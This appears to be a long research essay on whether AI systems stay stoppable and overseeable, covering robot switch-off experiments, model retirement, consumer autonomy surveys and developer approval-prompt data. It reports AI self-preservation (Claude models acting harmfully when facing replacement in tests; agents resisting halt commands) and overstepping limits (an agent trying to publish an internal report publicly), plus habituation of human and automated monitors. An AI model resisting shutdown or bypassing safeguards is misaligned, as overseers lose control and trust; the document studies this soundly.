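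A voice over a loudspeaker then told each person that they could switch Nao off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of those people left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. People who switched the robot off took 10.0 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not.

Because the sample was small, the true share of people who would leave an objecting robot on could plausibly be from about 19% to 45%. The difference between the groups is still too large to explain by chance. Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will.

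Horstmann and colleagues also varied how friendly the robot was. With some people it joked and talked about its birthday, and with others it stuck to the task. People liked the friendly version more and felt more stress after the decision, but friendliness did not significantly change how many left the robot on. In this short meeting, the robot's plea mattered more than people's affection for it. They hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had stuck to the task suddenly pleaded.

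Nobody had told these people to switch the robot off, and leaving it on harmed no one. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) did tell 106 people at the start to turn the robot off at the end, and the robot then asked them not to. A third left it on. People were more likely to comply with the robot if they had a more positive attitude to robots or if the request made them tense. Because the robot asked every participant, the experiment can't show how many would have ignored the instruction without the request, but it does suggest that an instruction is not enough to make everyone turn the robot off.

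In an earlier experiment, in 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had people play a game with a cat-like robot and then switch it off, after telling them that this would erase its memory and personality. Nobody refused, but people hesitated for an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it had been neither, according to IEEE Spectrum. The later results may differ partly because the instructions were different, but the robots, countries and decade were different too.

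How a machine stops also affects how people feel about stopping it. In Oberlender and Erel's *It was Tragic* (2025), 40 students sorted screws beside an industrial robotic arm and then turned it off. When the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, most students described the arm as having died, but when it first folded slowly inwards, most said it had gone to sleep. Designers could therefore make people more comfortable with stopping a machine without making it harder to stop. However, the gentler ending also made the students like the arm more, which may make people more reluctant to scrap it.

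In all these experiments, people had only just met the robot. Besides repeating a plea, a language model could answer objections, mention an unfinished project, and draw on months of private conversation. People might find this much harder to resist. But they might also have grown so used to chatbots' talk about their own feelings that they ignore it. The robot experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

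### Leaving a chat, retiring a model and stopping an agent

People use the language of shutdown for three quite different events.

| | What ends | Who has to act | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a chat | One conversation | The user | Time and messages after a goodbye |
| Retiring a model | Users' access to the model | The provider | Protest and the provider's response |
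| Stopping an agent | A task in progress | The owner, operator or provider | Whether the agent halts |

The farewell studies show that a message can delay a person who has already decided to leave a chat. An agent could delay its owner in the same way by replying to a stop command with a hint that something important was nearly finished. A minute's delay matters little in a chat with a companion, but it would matter to someone like Summer Yue, who ran to her computer while an agent deleted her emails. The comparison has limits. Jessie could not disable the button that ended the conversation. The people in the experiment also lost nothing by staying, while an owner who can see damage happening has a much better reason to ignore the hint.

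People caused the delay in GPT-4o's retirement, so the episode is evidence about OpenAI and its customers but provides almost no evidence about whether a model would resist being stopped. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method for testing whether agents halt in the middle of a task when an authorised operator tells them to, with a signature that lets the agent check that the request is genuine. The reasons agents gave for not complying included the importance of the task and doubts about the request's authority. A provider could still be reluctant to retire an agent that passed every such test, because customers loved it.

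A provider can also pause a model without retiring it. Most of what the #Keep4o users asked for, such as notice, explanations and a way to move a companion to a new model, concerns permanent withdrawal. A provider could promise these things and still reserve the right to suspend a model within minutes if it proved dangerous. The promises would then apply to what happens after the suspension. Users who object to any interruption would not accept this, but it answers the better arguments based on continuity and dependence.

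The robot experiments are most relevant to agents that people run themselves. When a provider hosts an agent, it can stop every copy at once, and users' feelings matter only if they lead users to pressure the company. When 100,000 people run an agent such as OpenClaw on their own machines, each of them has to shut down their own copy. If 1% refused because they were fond of it, 1,000 copies would still be running. Attachment could therefore be a bigger obstacle to shutting down agents that no company can switch off centrally. Publishing a beloved model's weights would make it one of those agents, because people could then run their own copies.

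### Commitments and laws

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also committed to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement. These commitments don't oblige Anthropic to keep offering old models to customers. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, which may make the decision to retire a model easier.

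OpenAI's promises have been looser. In its retirement notice, OpenAI says it will always be clear about what is changing and when. The #keep4o movement claims that Altman promised in August 2025 to give "plenty" of notice and said in October that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. Users then got 15 days' notice. A fixed minimum notice period, with an exception for safety, would have been easier to hold the company to.

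New York's and California's laws on companion apps don't set a notice period for retiring a model or deal specifically with how an app answers a goodbye. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for children, including regular reminders to take a break. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and an extra minute of chat would rarely be that harmful.

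### A study that could settle the question

None of this evidence shows whether attachment would delay a shutdown that people knew was needed for safety. Nobody was in danger in the experiments, and GPT-4o's retirement was mainly a product decision.

A provider could test whether attachment makes people slower to switch off an agent they have used for months. It would randomly give new customers one of two equally capable versions, one with a name, a stable character and a warm manner, and the other plain. After six months, the provider would tell everyone that it had found a fault that could harm other people, and ask them to switch the agent off until the fault was fixed. In each group, half of the agents would accept this without comment and half would ask to stay on. The provider would count how many agents were still running after an hour and after a day.

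Comparing the warm and plain agents that made no objection would isolate the effect of attachment, because participants in both groups would lose the same practical help. Comparing agents that objected with agents that didn't would isolate the effect of objecting. To detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of people who left their agent on, the study would need about 700 people in each comparison group. Participants would have to agree in advance to safety drills without knowing when they would happen, and the provider would need a central off switch in case of a real fault.

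This would test owners but not companies. To test companies, an independent auditor would need confidential records from several providers showing when safety staff first recommended withdrawing a model, when the company withdrew it, and how many customers were attached to it at the time. If companies took longer to withdraw models that customers were attached to than equally profitable and similarly dangerous models that they weren't, attachment would be the likely cause. There may be too few such cases for a firm answer, and companies have little reason to volunteer the dates.

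## How much autonomy consumers want and use

The people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o were attached to a product they already used. Most consumers are still deciding whether to let an AI agent do anything for them. Surveys record what they say they want (stated preferences), while sign-ups and orders show what they choose, use or pay for (revealed preferences). Both matter to the argument about demand, because companies have little reason to build agents that act without being asked for the mass market if most consumers would rather do things themselves.

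### What people say they would allow

In October 2026 Conjointly, a market research firm in Sydney, asked 1,442 Australian adults whether they would consider using a personal AI agent. 26% said yes, 51% said no and 23% were unsure (Laguilles 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). Conjointly also asked which of ten common tasks they would let an agent do without checking with them first, and half of the respondents chose none.

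| Task done without approval | Share who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Adding items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiating a lower bill | 19% |
| Managing a calendar | 17% |
| Making a restaurant reservation | 17% |
| Booking flights or holidays | 8% |
| Making a purchase | 7% |

About as many of these Australians would let an agent negotiate a bill as manage their calendar, even though negotiating seems to require more autonomy. The agent has to argue with a company and perhaps agree to terms on its owner's behalf. Far fewer would let it spend money, so they seem to care less about how much an agent does alone than about what it could cost them.

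Some of the reluctance is also lack of interest. If half the sample would let an agent do at least one task unsupervised and only 26% would consider using an agent, then at least 24% would allow a task but did not say they would consider using one. Better safeguards would do little to persuade these people.

Age made the largest difference. Among people under 30, 38% would consider an agent, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 55 and 12% of those over 55. Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans the same questions and found them somewhat keener. Among them, 32% would consider an agent, and 40% would not trust one with any of the ten tasks.

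Other surveys in 2026 gave very different figures, mostly because their questions differed. The marketing agency Croud found that 69% of Americans were open to AI buying things on their behalf, according to MediaPost's *Study* (2026), but people who are open to the idea may still want to approve every purchase. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, covers a report whose headline was that most people trust such an agent more than their best friend. Yet only one in ten consumers in that report trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, describes European research that similarly found people comfortable with AI advice but mostly not ready to give an agent control of their money.

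Survey results also depend on what respondents take "agent" to mean. SEON, a fraud prevention company, surveyed 2,026 US adults and found that 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). Conjointly found that only 32% of Americans would consider using a personal agent, so many of SEON's respondents were probably thinking of chatbots. Half of SEON's respondents were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details even for a purchase they had requested. Millennials were the least worried, at 34%, compared with 47% of Gen Z, who are younger, so youth alone doesn't explain willingness to share card details.

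### How preferences change with risk

Surveys about "AI agents" leave people to imagine the product. Three small studies described specific machines and tasks instead.

Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people with driving licences, nearly all living in Germany, how much an assistant in their car should do by itself. Participants chose one or more of five levels of autonomy for each of 14 functions, from changing the song to overtaking the vehicle ahead.

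| Level | What the assistant does | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the driver does the task | 575 |
| 1 | Suggests or preselects an option | 465 |
| 2 | Acts once the driver approves | 534 |
| 3 | Acts unless the driver vetoes it | 258 |
| 4 | Acts | 245 |

People in the study chose approval about twice as often as a veto, the option closest to a stop button. This weakens the case for replacing approval prompts with a good stop control. Drivers may be a special case, though, because they have to watch the road and could easily miss the moment to object, while someone whose agent is selling a car over several days has more time to do so.

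Drivers wanted less autonomy for functions that they thought could endanger them, embarrass them or expose private information, and more for functions that could make them safer. But risk doesn't explain all the answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, drivers wanted less autonomy for changing the song (1.11 on average) than for overtaking (1.48), even though a badly chosen song does no harm. Presumably people like choosing their music. Weather updates, which few people enjoy looking up, scored highest at 2.77.

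The drivers also disagreed a great deal. Differences between functions accounted for 20% of the variation in the preferred level, and general differences between people accounted for another 20%. The remaining 60% came from individual drivers' views about particular functions, along with noise. A manufacturer could therefore choose a sensible default for each function that still would not suit many of its customers.

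In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people at an American university compared four versions of a household robot. The first was fully autonomous and could start chores nobody had asked for. The second acted alone but learned from its owner's demonstrations. A hired professional steered the third remotely, and the owner steered the fourth. Participants rated how much control they would feel they had over each, then ranked the four for several tasks.

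People mostly preferred the two robots that acted alone when the task was watering plants or fetching the mail. They overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and ranked the fully autonomous one last, when it was preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery. The pattern is much the same as in the Australian survey, except that the risk here was to health rather than money.

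People's feeling of control depended less on whether a robot acted alone than on who determined its behavior. On a scale from 1 to 5, Yang and colleagues' statistical model predicts a control rating of 3.4 for a robot the owner steers, 2.5 for one that acts alone after the owner teaches it, and 1.5 for one that acts alone on its manufacturer's program. This complicates the idea that buyers want corrigible AI, because some customers may resent the developer's power to correct an agent while valuing their own. All four robots in the study had the same on-off switch, so participants never had to say how much they valued being able to stop one.

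The sample was tiny, and 18 of the 21 were women. Nobody actually used a robot.

### Help that arrives overnight

Timing may matter as much as risk. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) presented 30 students and professionals with 14 scenarios about agents that start work nobody requested. Participants accepted the agent's work 26.7% of the time when it was correct but competed with what the user was doing, and 97.8% of the time when the agent did it overnight, even though the user would have to correct it in the morning. When the help would take only ten minutes to review and didn't interfere with anything, 64.4% still preferred that the agent wait.

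These respondents were already familiar with agents, so they were probably more receptive than the average consumer. Their answers still suggest that an agent could sell well if it works for hours while its owner sleeps and leaves something to review. But the owner can't stop the agent while asleep. There is little risk in this if the agent only drafts a report, but an agent that sends emails can do harm before the owner wakes up.

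Participants cared about permission even when nothing went wrong. In one scenario, a user tells an agent always to ask before adding a review session for a language class to the calendar. The agent asks on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session and a reminder without asking. This creates no conflict, and the agent reports what it has done. Across such scenarios, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when a well-behaved agent overstepped, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent that had overstepped went back to asking. In logs where the agent behaved, overstepped and behaved again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although people rated the final action as appropriate.

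This result somewhat supports the view that buyers will insist on obedience, since the participants objected to disobedience that had done the user no harm. But they were reading logs about somebody else's calendar, and the researchers had made the unapproved action easy to see. A busy owner might never notice it, or might be glad that the session was booked.

Current agents are not very good at judging how much to do on their own. Oh and colleagues tested nine language models with simulated users, who might want an agent to prepare work quietly, suggest it or carry it out, depending on the task. Claude Opus 5 did best, matching the user's preference 52.4% of the time. The other eight matched it between 39% and 51% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. Language models used as judges mostly missed the mismatches and gave high trust scores to agents that did the task well. A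 company that relied on such judges to tune its product could miss behaviour that makes people trust the product less.

### What sign-ups and stars measure

Personal agents have had a faster start than polls suggested. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent Muse by 21 October 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Reaching that number took a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. About one person in 40 in the two countries had an account, which is a lot for a new product but well below the 32% of Americans who told Conjointly they would consider an agent.

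An account shows that someone was curious enough to sign up, but not whether they came back, connected their email or let the agent do anything unsupervised. Meta can also promote Muse to the billions of people on its other apps, so many accounts may belong to people who were not looking for an agent.

OpenClaw's 60,000 early GitHub stars are harder still to interpret. A star takes one click and remains even if the person never installs the software or deletes it the next day. People can also create fake accounts to award stars. Stars can miss real users too, since someone who uses OpenClaw daily may not have a GitHub account. Downloads track use more closely, but one person may download a program several times, and automated systems download software whenever they rebuild a project.

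As an invented example, if a fifth of those 60,000 people installed the agent and a quarter of those still used it after a month, it would have 3,000 regular users. If another 30,000 people used it regularly but had never starred it, the total would be 33,000 with the same star count.

In their stories, the enthusiasts praised OpenClaw for getting results without supervision, such as the cheaper car and the appeal against an insurer. Oh and colleagues provide a small check on this reputation by running the same models in OpenClaw and in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Moving Claude Opus 5 to OpenClaw raised its score for useful work by 4.6% and its score for timing by 21.1%, but lowered its score for matching users' wishes about permission by 3.8%, so it was slightly more likely to do more, or less, than its user wanted. For five models whose weights anyone can download,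 the move lowered the score for useful work by 3.6 points on average, so OpenClaw's appeal probably depends on the model inside it.

### Four Uber rides

Orders placed by agents are better evidence of use than account numbers, and so far there are hardly any. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber's chief financial officer told analysts AI agents had booked four rides and 500 food deliveries in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million rides and deliveries combined. That is about one in 635,000. Even if Muse had placed all of these orders, there would have been only one per 20,000 Muse accounts. DoorDash's chief executive spoke of "maybe several hundred orders in total", and Airbnb's said that agents produced a negligible number of its nearly half a million bookings a day.

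These companies may be undercounting, since an agent that opens a browser and uses its owner's login could look like the owner. They also have a reason to play down other firms' agents, because they are building their own AI tools and would probably rather not have Meta or OpenAI standing between them and their customers. Still, the true figure would have to be many thousands of times higher than reported for agents to make up even 1% of Uber's orders.

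The executives' explanations are about time and enjoyment, and have little to do with fear of losing control. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the median customer takes 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. An agent can't save much of that time, especially if it has to ask for approval. Airbnb's Brian Chesky said that booking a trip takes a long time, but that 80% of travellers say they like the research. For them, as for the drivers who wanted to pick their own songs, an agent would be taking over the enjoyable part.

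Trust also matters. Michael Klein of Talkdesk, which sells customer-service software, told Osmonbekov that shoppers want to know where, how and why an agent will use their card details before they share them. The order figures can't distinguish people who avoid agents for this reason from those who find using the app quicker.

Shoppers seem happier with AI that stops before the checkout. Uber Eats has a tool that fills a basket from a photo of a handwritten grocery list and lets the customer check it. Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi said these baskets are roughly twice the average size. The tool may not make anyone buy more, since people with long lists are the most likely to use it, but its use shows that customers accept AI help with a tedious job.

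Ordering rides and takeaways is a narrow test of demand for autonomy. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example of a dot that monitors an internet bill, flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. No delivery company would see that work. Consumers also have the best reason to want persistence for jobs like this, because most people find them dull and forget to do them. Negotiating a bill came second in the Australian survey, and nearly everyone in the study of proactive agents accepted help that arrived overnight. If personal agents catch on, background chores look like a more promising start than ordering taxis.

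### Whether enthusiasts set the defaults

Early users of agents differ from the public in ways that could affect the agents everyone else gets. *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) cites data from PYMNTS Intelligence, a research group that studies payments, which suggest that experience with AI and pressure in people's lives predict who will hand over control first. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI started with subscribers to its $100 plan because Dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use Dots.

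What OpenAI learned from that group may well have influenced the product, but there is little sign that enthusiasts' tastes have determined the most sensitive setting, which is whether the agent needs approval to spend money. When Dots reached the $20 plan in December 2026, purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet still needed the user's approval, as Muse's purchases do. Both defaults suit the large majority who told pollsters they would not let an agent pay without asking. OpenAI had also tested Dots with some $20 subscribers in November, so its evidence no longer came only from people who paid $100.

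Commercial caution may explain this as well as any survey could, since one unwanted purchase can lead to a refund, an angry customer and a news story. That caution doesn't protect settings that rarely lead to complaints, such as how often an agent looks for something to do or which tasks count as low-risk. If early adopters are quietly shaping defaults, they are most likely shaping these. Employees who get Dots from OpenAI by default through ChatGPT Enterprise are in an even weaker position, since they may not have chosen the software.

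A company could show whether early adopters' preferences predict those of later users by publishing the settings its early users chose, the defaults it then gave to later users, and how many later users changed them. If most later users who opened the settings reduced the agent's autonomy, early adopters' preferences would be a poor guide to theirs. If most increased it, that would suggest the public is less cautious than it tells pollsters.

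### Agents that nobody can switch off

If many customers paid for an agent advertised as impossible to switch off, that would be the clearest evidence that some buyers want incorrigibility, and it would count heavily against the view that everybody insists on obedience.

No popular agent is of this kind. OpenAI is instead adding a view in which users can follow their dots' current tasks and stop any of them, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*. OpenClaw comes closest, because no company can shut down every copy, but each owner can still stop their own.

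Developers of smaller projects may well promise an agent beyond anyone's control, but they can launch one because the idea interests them or attracts attention, without having any customers who want it. Judging demand would require knowing how many people paid, how long they stayed, and whether they chose the agent because nobody could stop it or despite that. A project with 1,000 regular users would have one for every 10,000 Muse accounts, which would be almost no evidence about what consumers in general want. Still, a single agent that really couldn't be stopped might be dangerous however few people had wanted it.

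### Whether reluctance fades with experience

Australians who refuse to let an agent book a flight today may come to accept it, as many people did with typing a card number into a website. Some evidence fits this. PYMNTS found that people with more AI experience are readier to hand over control, and Americans, who could already sign up for Muse, are more willing than Australians. But these findings compare different people at one time. Those who already liked the idea of agents would have tried AI sooner, so their experience may be a result of their willingness. Zepf and colleagues expect that drivers may accept more autonomy if they see clear benefits, but call this an open question.

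Usage records can overstate how many consumers want autonomy, because people who dislike it may stop using the agent. Suppose 100 people try an agent that acts without asking, and 30 like it. If 50 of the other 70 give up within a month, 30 of the remaining 50 users like it, so approval has risen from 30% to 60% without anyone changing their mind.

A useful study would therefore have to follow the same people over time, including those who quit. Researchers could give a random half of the volunteers free use of an agent for six months, and ask everyone Conjointly's questions about the ten tasks before and after. To detect a rise from 7% to 12% in the share who would allow unapproved purchases, they would need about 540 people in each half. The agent's records would show which approval prompts people turned off, how soon, and whether they turned them back on after a mistake. The study of proactive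 agents suggests that a single overstep could undo months of growing trust.

The researchers would also have to ask about stopping an agent separately from approving its actions, a distinction missing from these surveys and experiments. If people dropped the approval prompts but still checked that they could halt the agent, that would support the view that companies can sell autonomy and shutdownability together. If they also lost interest in the stop control, demand would be eroding shutdownability much as its critics fear, even though no one had asked for an agent that disobeys. Software developers have worked with agents for longer than most consumers, and records of when developers approve an agent's actions or interrupt it are the closest existing substitute for such a study.

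## How software developers supervise coding agents

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on a developer's computer, and the software that runs it can log each approval prompt and interruption. These logs are better evidence of revealed preference than the number of accounts, because they record what people let an agent do during work that matters to them. Coding is also the largest use of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's API.

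### What changes with experience

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions for that study, including sessions in Claude Code, and divided the work into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
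| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so people who ran it without prompts had chosen to.

The longest turns also got longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it. But the figure then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled, and the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth in long turns reflects a small group of heavy users.

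Anthropic's explanation for the table is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for problems. People who approve every action seldom need to interrupt the agent, because they can reject an action before it runs.

So interruptions could rise while people stop the agent less often overall. Suppose each turn includes five prompts and a new user refuses 3% of them, the rate Anthropic reported in August. That user would refuse at least one prompt in about 14% of turns. The new user also interrupts 5% of turns, so they would stop the agent in up to 19% of turns, about twice as often as an experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9%. With only one prompt per turn, the new user would stop the agent in at most 8% of turns, slightly less often than the experienced user.

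As with consumers, some of the difference may also come from which developers keep using the agents, since the approval figure passes 40% only at roughly the 750th session.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic, although about 69% of its data comes from Claude Code. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they waited for it to stop, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

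### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of prompts, and used the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

If 97 commands in 100 are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, a lower rate than that of the careless owner in the earlier car-selling example, who caught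 a fifth of the bad cases.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of them.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the automated review would have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest workers.

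The testers also had less at stake than most developers because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. Someone whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But a developer at work may go through hundreds of prompts without seeing a dangerous one, and isn't trying to impress an evaluator.

Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Its current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes this as the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. The company behind Cursor, another code editor, has done the same for new users. Gomes and McPeak give a similar reason in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*: people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

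Both companies gain from this conclusion, because they sell agents and an agent that rarely stops to ask is more useful. In its announcement, Anthropic says that automated review lets Claude work for longer, and that business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), though those customers may already have been more productive. The announcement also includes a security test in which OpenAI's rival agent did worse. The 13.6% figure may still be right, but it would be much more convincing if independent researchers got a similar result with developers working on their own code.

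Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if they see few enough approval prompts to read them properly.

### What developers chose before the default changed

The settings people chose are the clearest sign of what they wanted. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let at least some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

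This fits the earlier calculation of the burden that approval places on a user, and it supports the claim that demand leads to the removal of approval prompts. It is weaker evidence that developers wanted no checks at all, because many of them could in practice choose only between constant prompts and none. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted automated review because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Its engineers may have been happy with a safeguard that didn't interrupt them.

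The new default will make later figures harder to interpret, because people who never open the settings now mostly work without prompts too. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes switching to automated review by choice in June and no longer reviewing plans as a separate step.

### How reviewing finished code changes

Developers can also catch mistakes by reviewing an agent's pull requests before accepting them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

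In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Easier reviews probably don't explain the change either, because the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller.

The researchers consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, they may have had too much to review, or they may have begun to approve out of habit. They favour habit combined with a growing workload, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. I put less weight on that pattern than they do, because reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the code had improved and they found fewer problems.

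Yu and colleagues have some evidence against the explanation that the agents' code got better. Approval was more closely related to how many agent pull requests a person had reviewed than to the date, whereas improvements to the agents should have affected everyone at about the same time. But a reviewer's experience increases as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the study did not measure code quality directly. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied the same 400 reviewers again and found that their comments had not become less specific or less useful by four standard measures. People who had stopped reading the code would probably have written vaguer comments, so this makes habit alone a less likely explanation.

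### How oversight skills could decay

Habituation makes people less attentive, and long use of agents might also make them worse at spotting mistakes even when they are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". Part of the argument, also made by Gwern, is that overseers lose their skill when they rarely intervene. Operators also follow what is happening less closely, and they have to step in only when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they most need both skill and awareness. People who learn a job using an agent may never acquire the skill.

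In the survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about losing their understanding of their own code. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) spent quite a while working out how to make a change as small as adjusting a font size, because an agent had written the code.

A break may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but one who has forgotten how a system works needs to practise. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular work without AI. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it is evidence of fatigue, not lost skill. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from other kinds of work or from people's own accounts, and nobody has yet measured how quickly developers who use agents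 lose skill.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge a search engine's results, but they have to authorise an agent's actions as it works. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason not to wait for adaptation, but it doesn't show that developers can't adapt by checking different things.

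### Whether developers have moved their oversight

Anthropic's figures suggest that developers review an agent's plans more carefully than its individual actions. Users approve 97% of Claude's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents, and one plan can cover hundreds of actions.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that they also put a lot of effort into planning. The developers drafted plans with the agent, broke large tasks into small ones and sometimes wrote the crucial part of the code themselves, but they rarely watched the agent work. Many treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Relying on plans and tests saves time, but approving a plan offers no protection if the agent departs from it halfway through.

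Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command. There are many reasonable ways to build a program, so a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. The 39% figure shows that people care about the result, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

People can also be less independent in these larger decisions than they think. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts analyze a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points the analysts had to choose between two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which one the agent would argue for. They took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation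 more their own than the agent's.

Following the agent did no obvious harm here, because both options were reasonable. But reviewing plans instead of commands helps less if the agent also influences what people think of the plan.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, provides the best evidence on how these habits fit together. The survey found no sign that developers who relaxed one kind of oversight made up for it with another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the finished code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who allowed agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at actions and used no more safeguards than other developers.

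Developers who knew about the risks reported checking agents' actions less carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. The figures are self-reported, and the most careless developers may not realise how careless they are.

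Even so, 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Anthropic's records show a similar pattern. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

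Developers therefore seem to have kept the oversight that gets them the code they want and dropped much of the oversight that prevents accidents. This is a reasonable use of limited attention if accidents are rare, but it works poorly for catching the few that happen. Both readings are thus partly right, depending on what the oversight is for.

Anthropic concluded in February that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiment with planted commands supports that conclusion. Anthropic also proposed that rules focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. That proposal needs separate evidence, because a developer who can intervene may still not notice a reason to.

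### Stopping an agent in time

An interruption prevents harm only if it comes before the harmful action. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. People pay for agents that persist through obstacles, but Claude should not have worked around this one. The automated review blocked the attempt. Without it, a developer who checked every ten minutes would probably have found the report already online.

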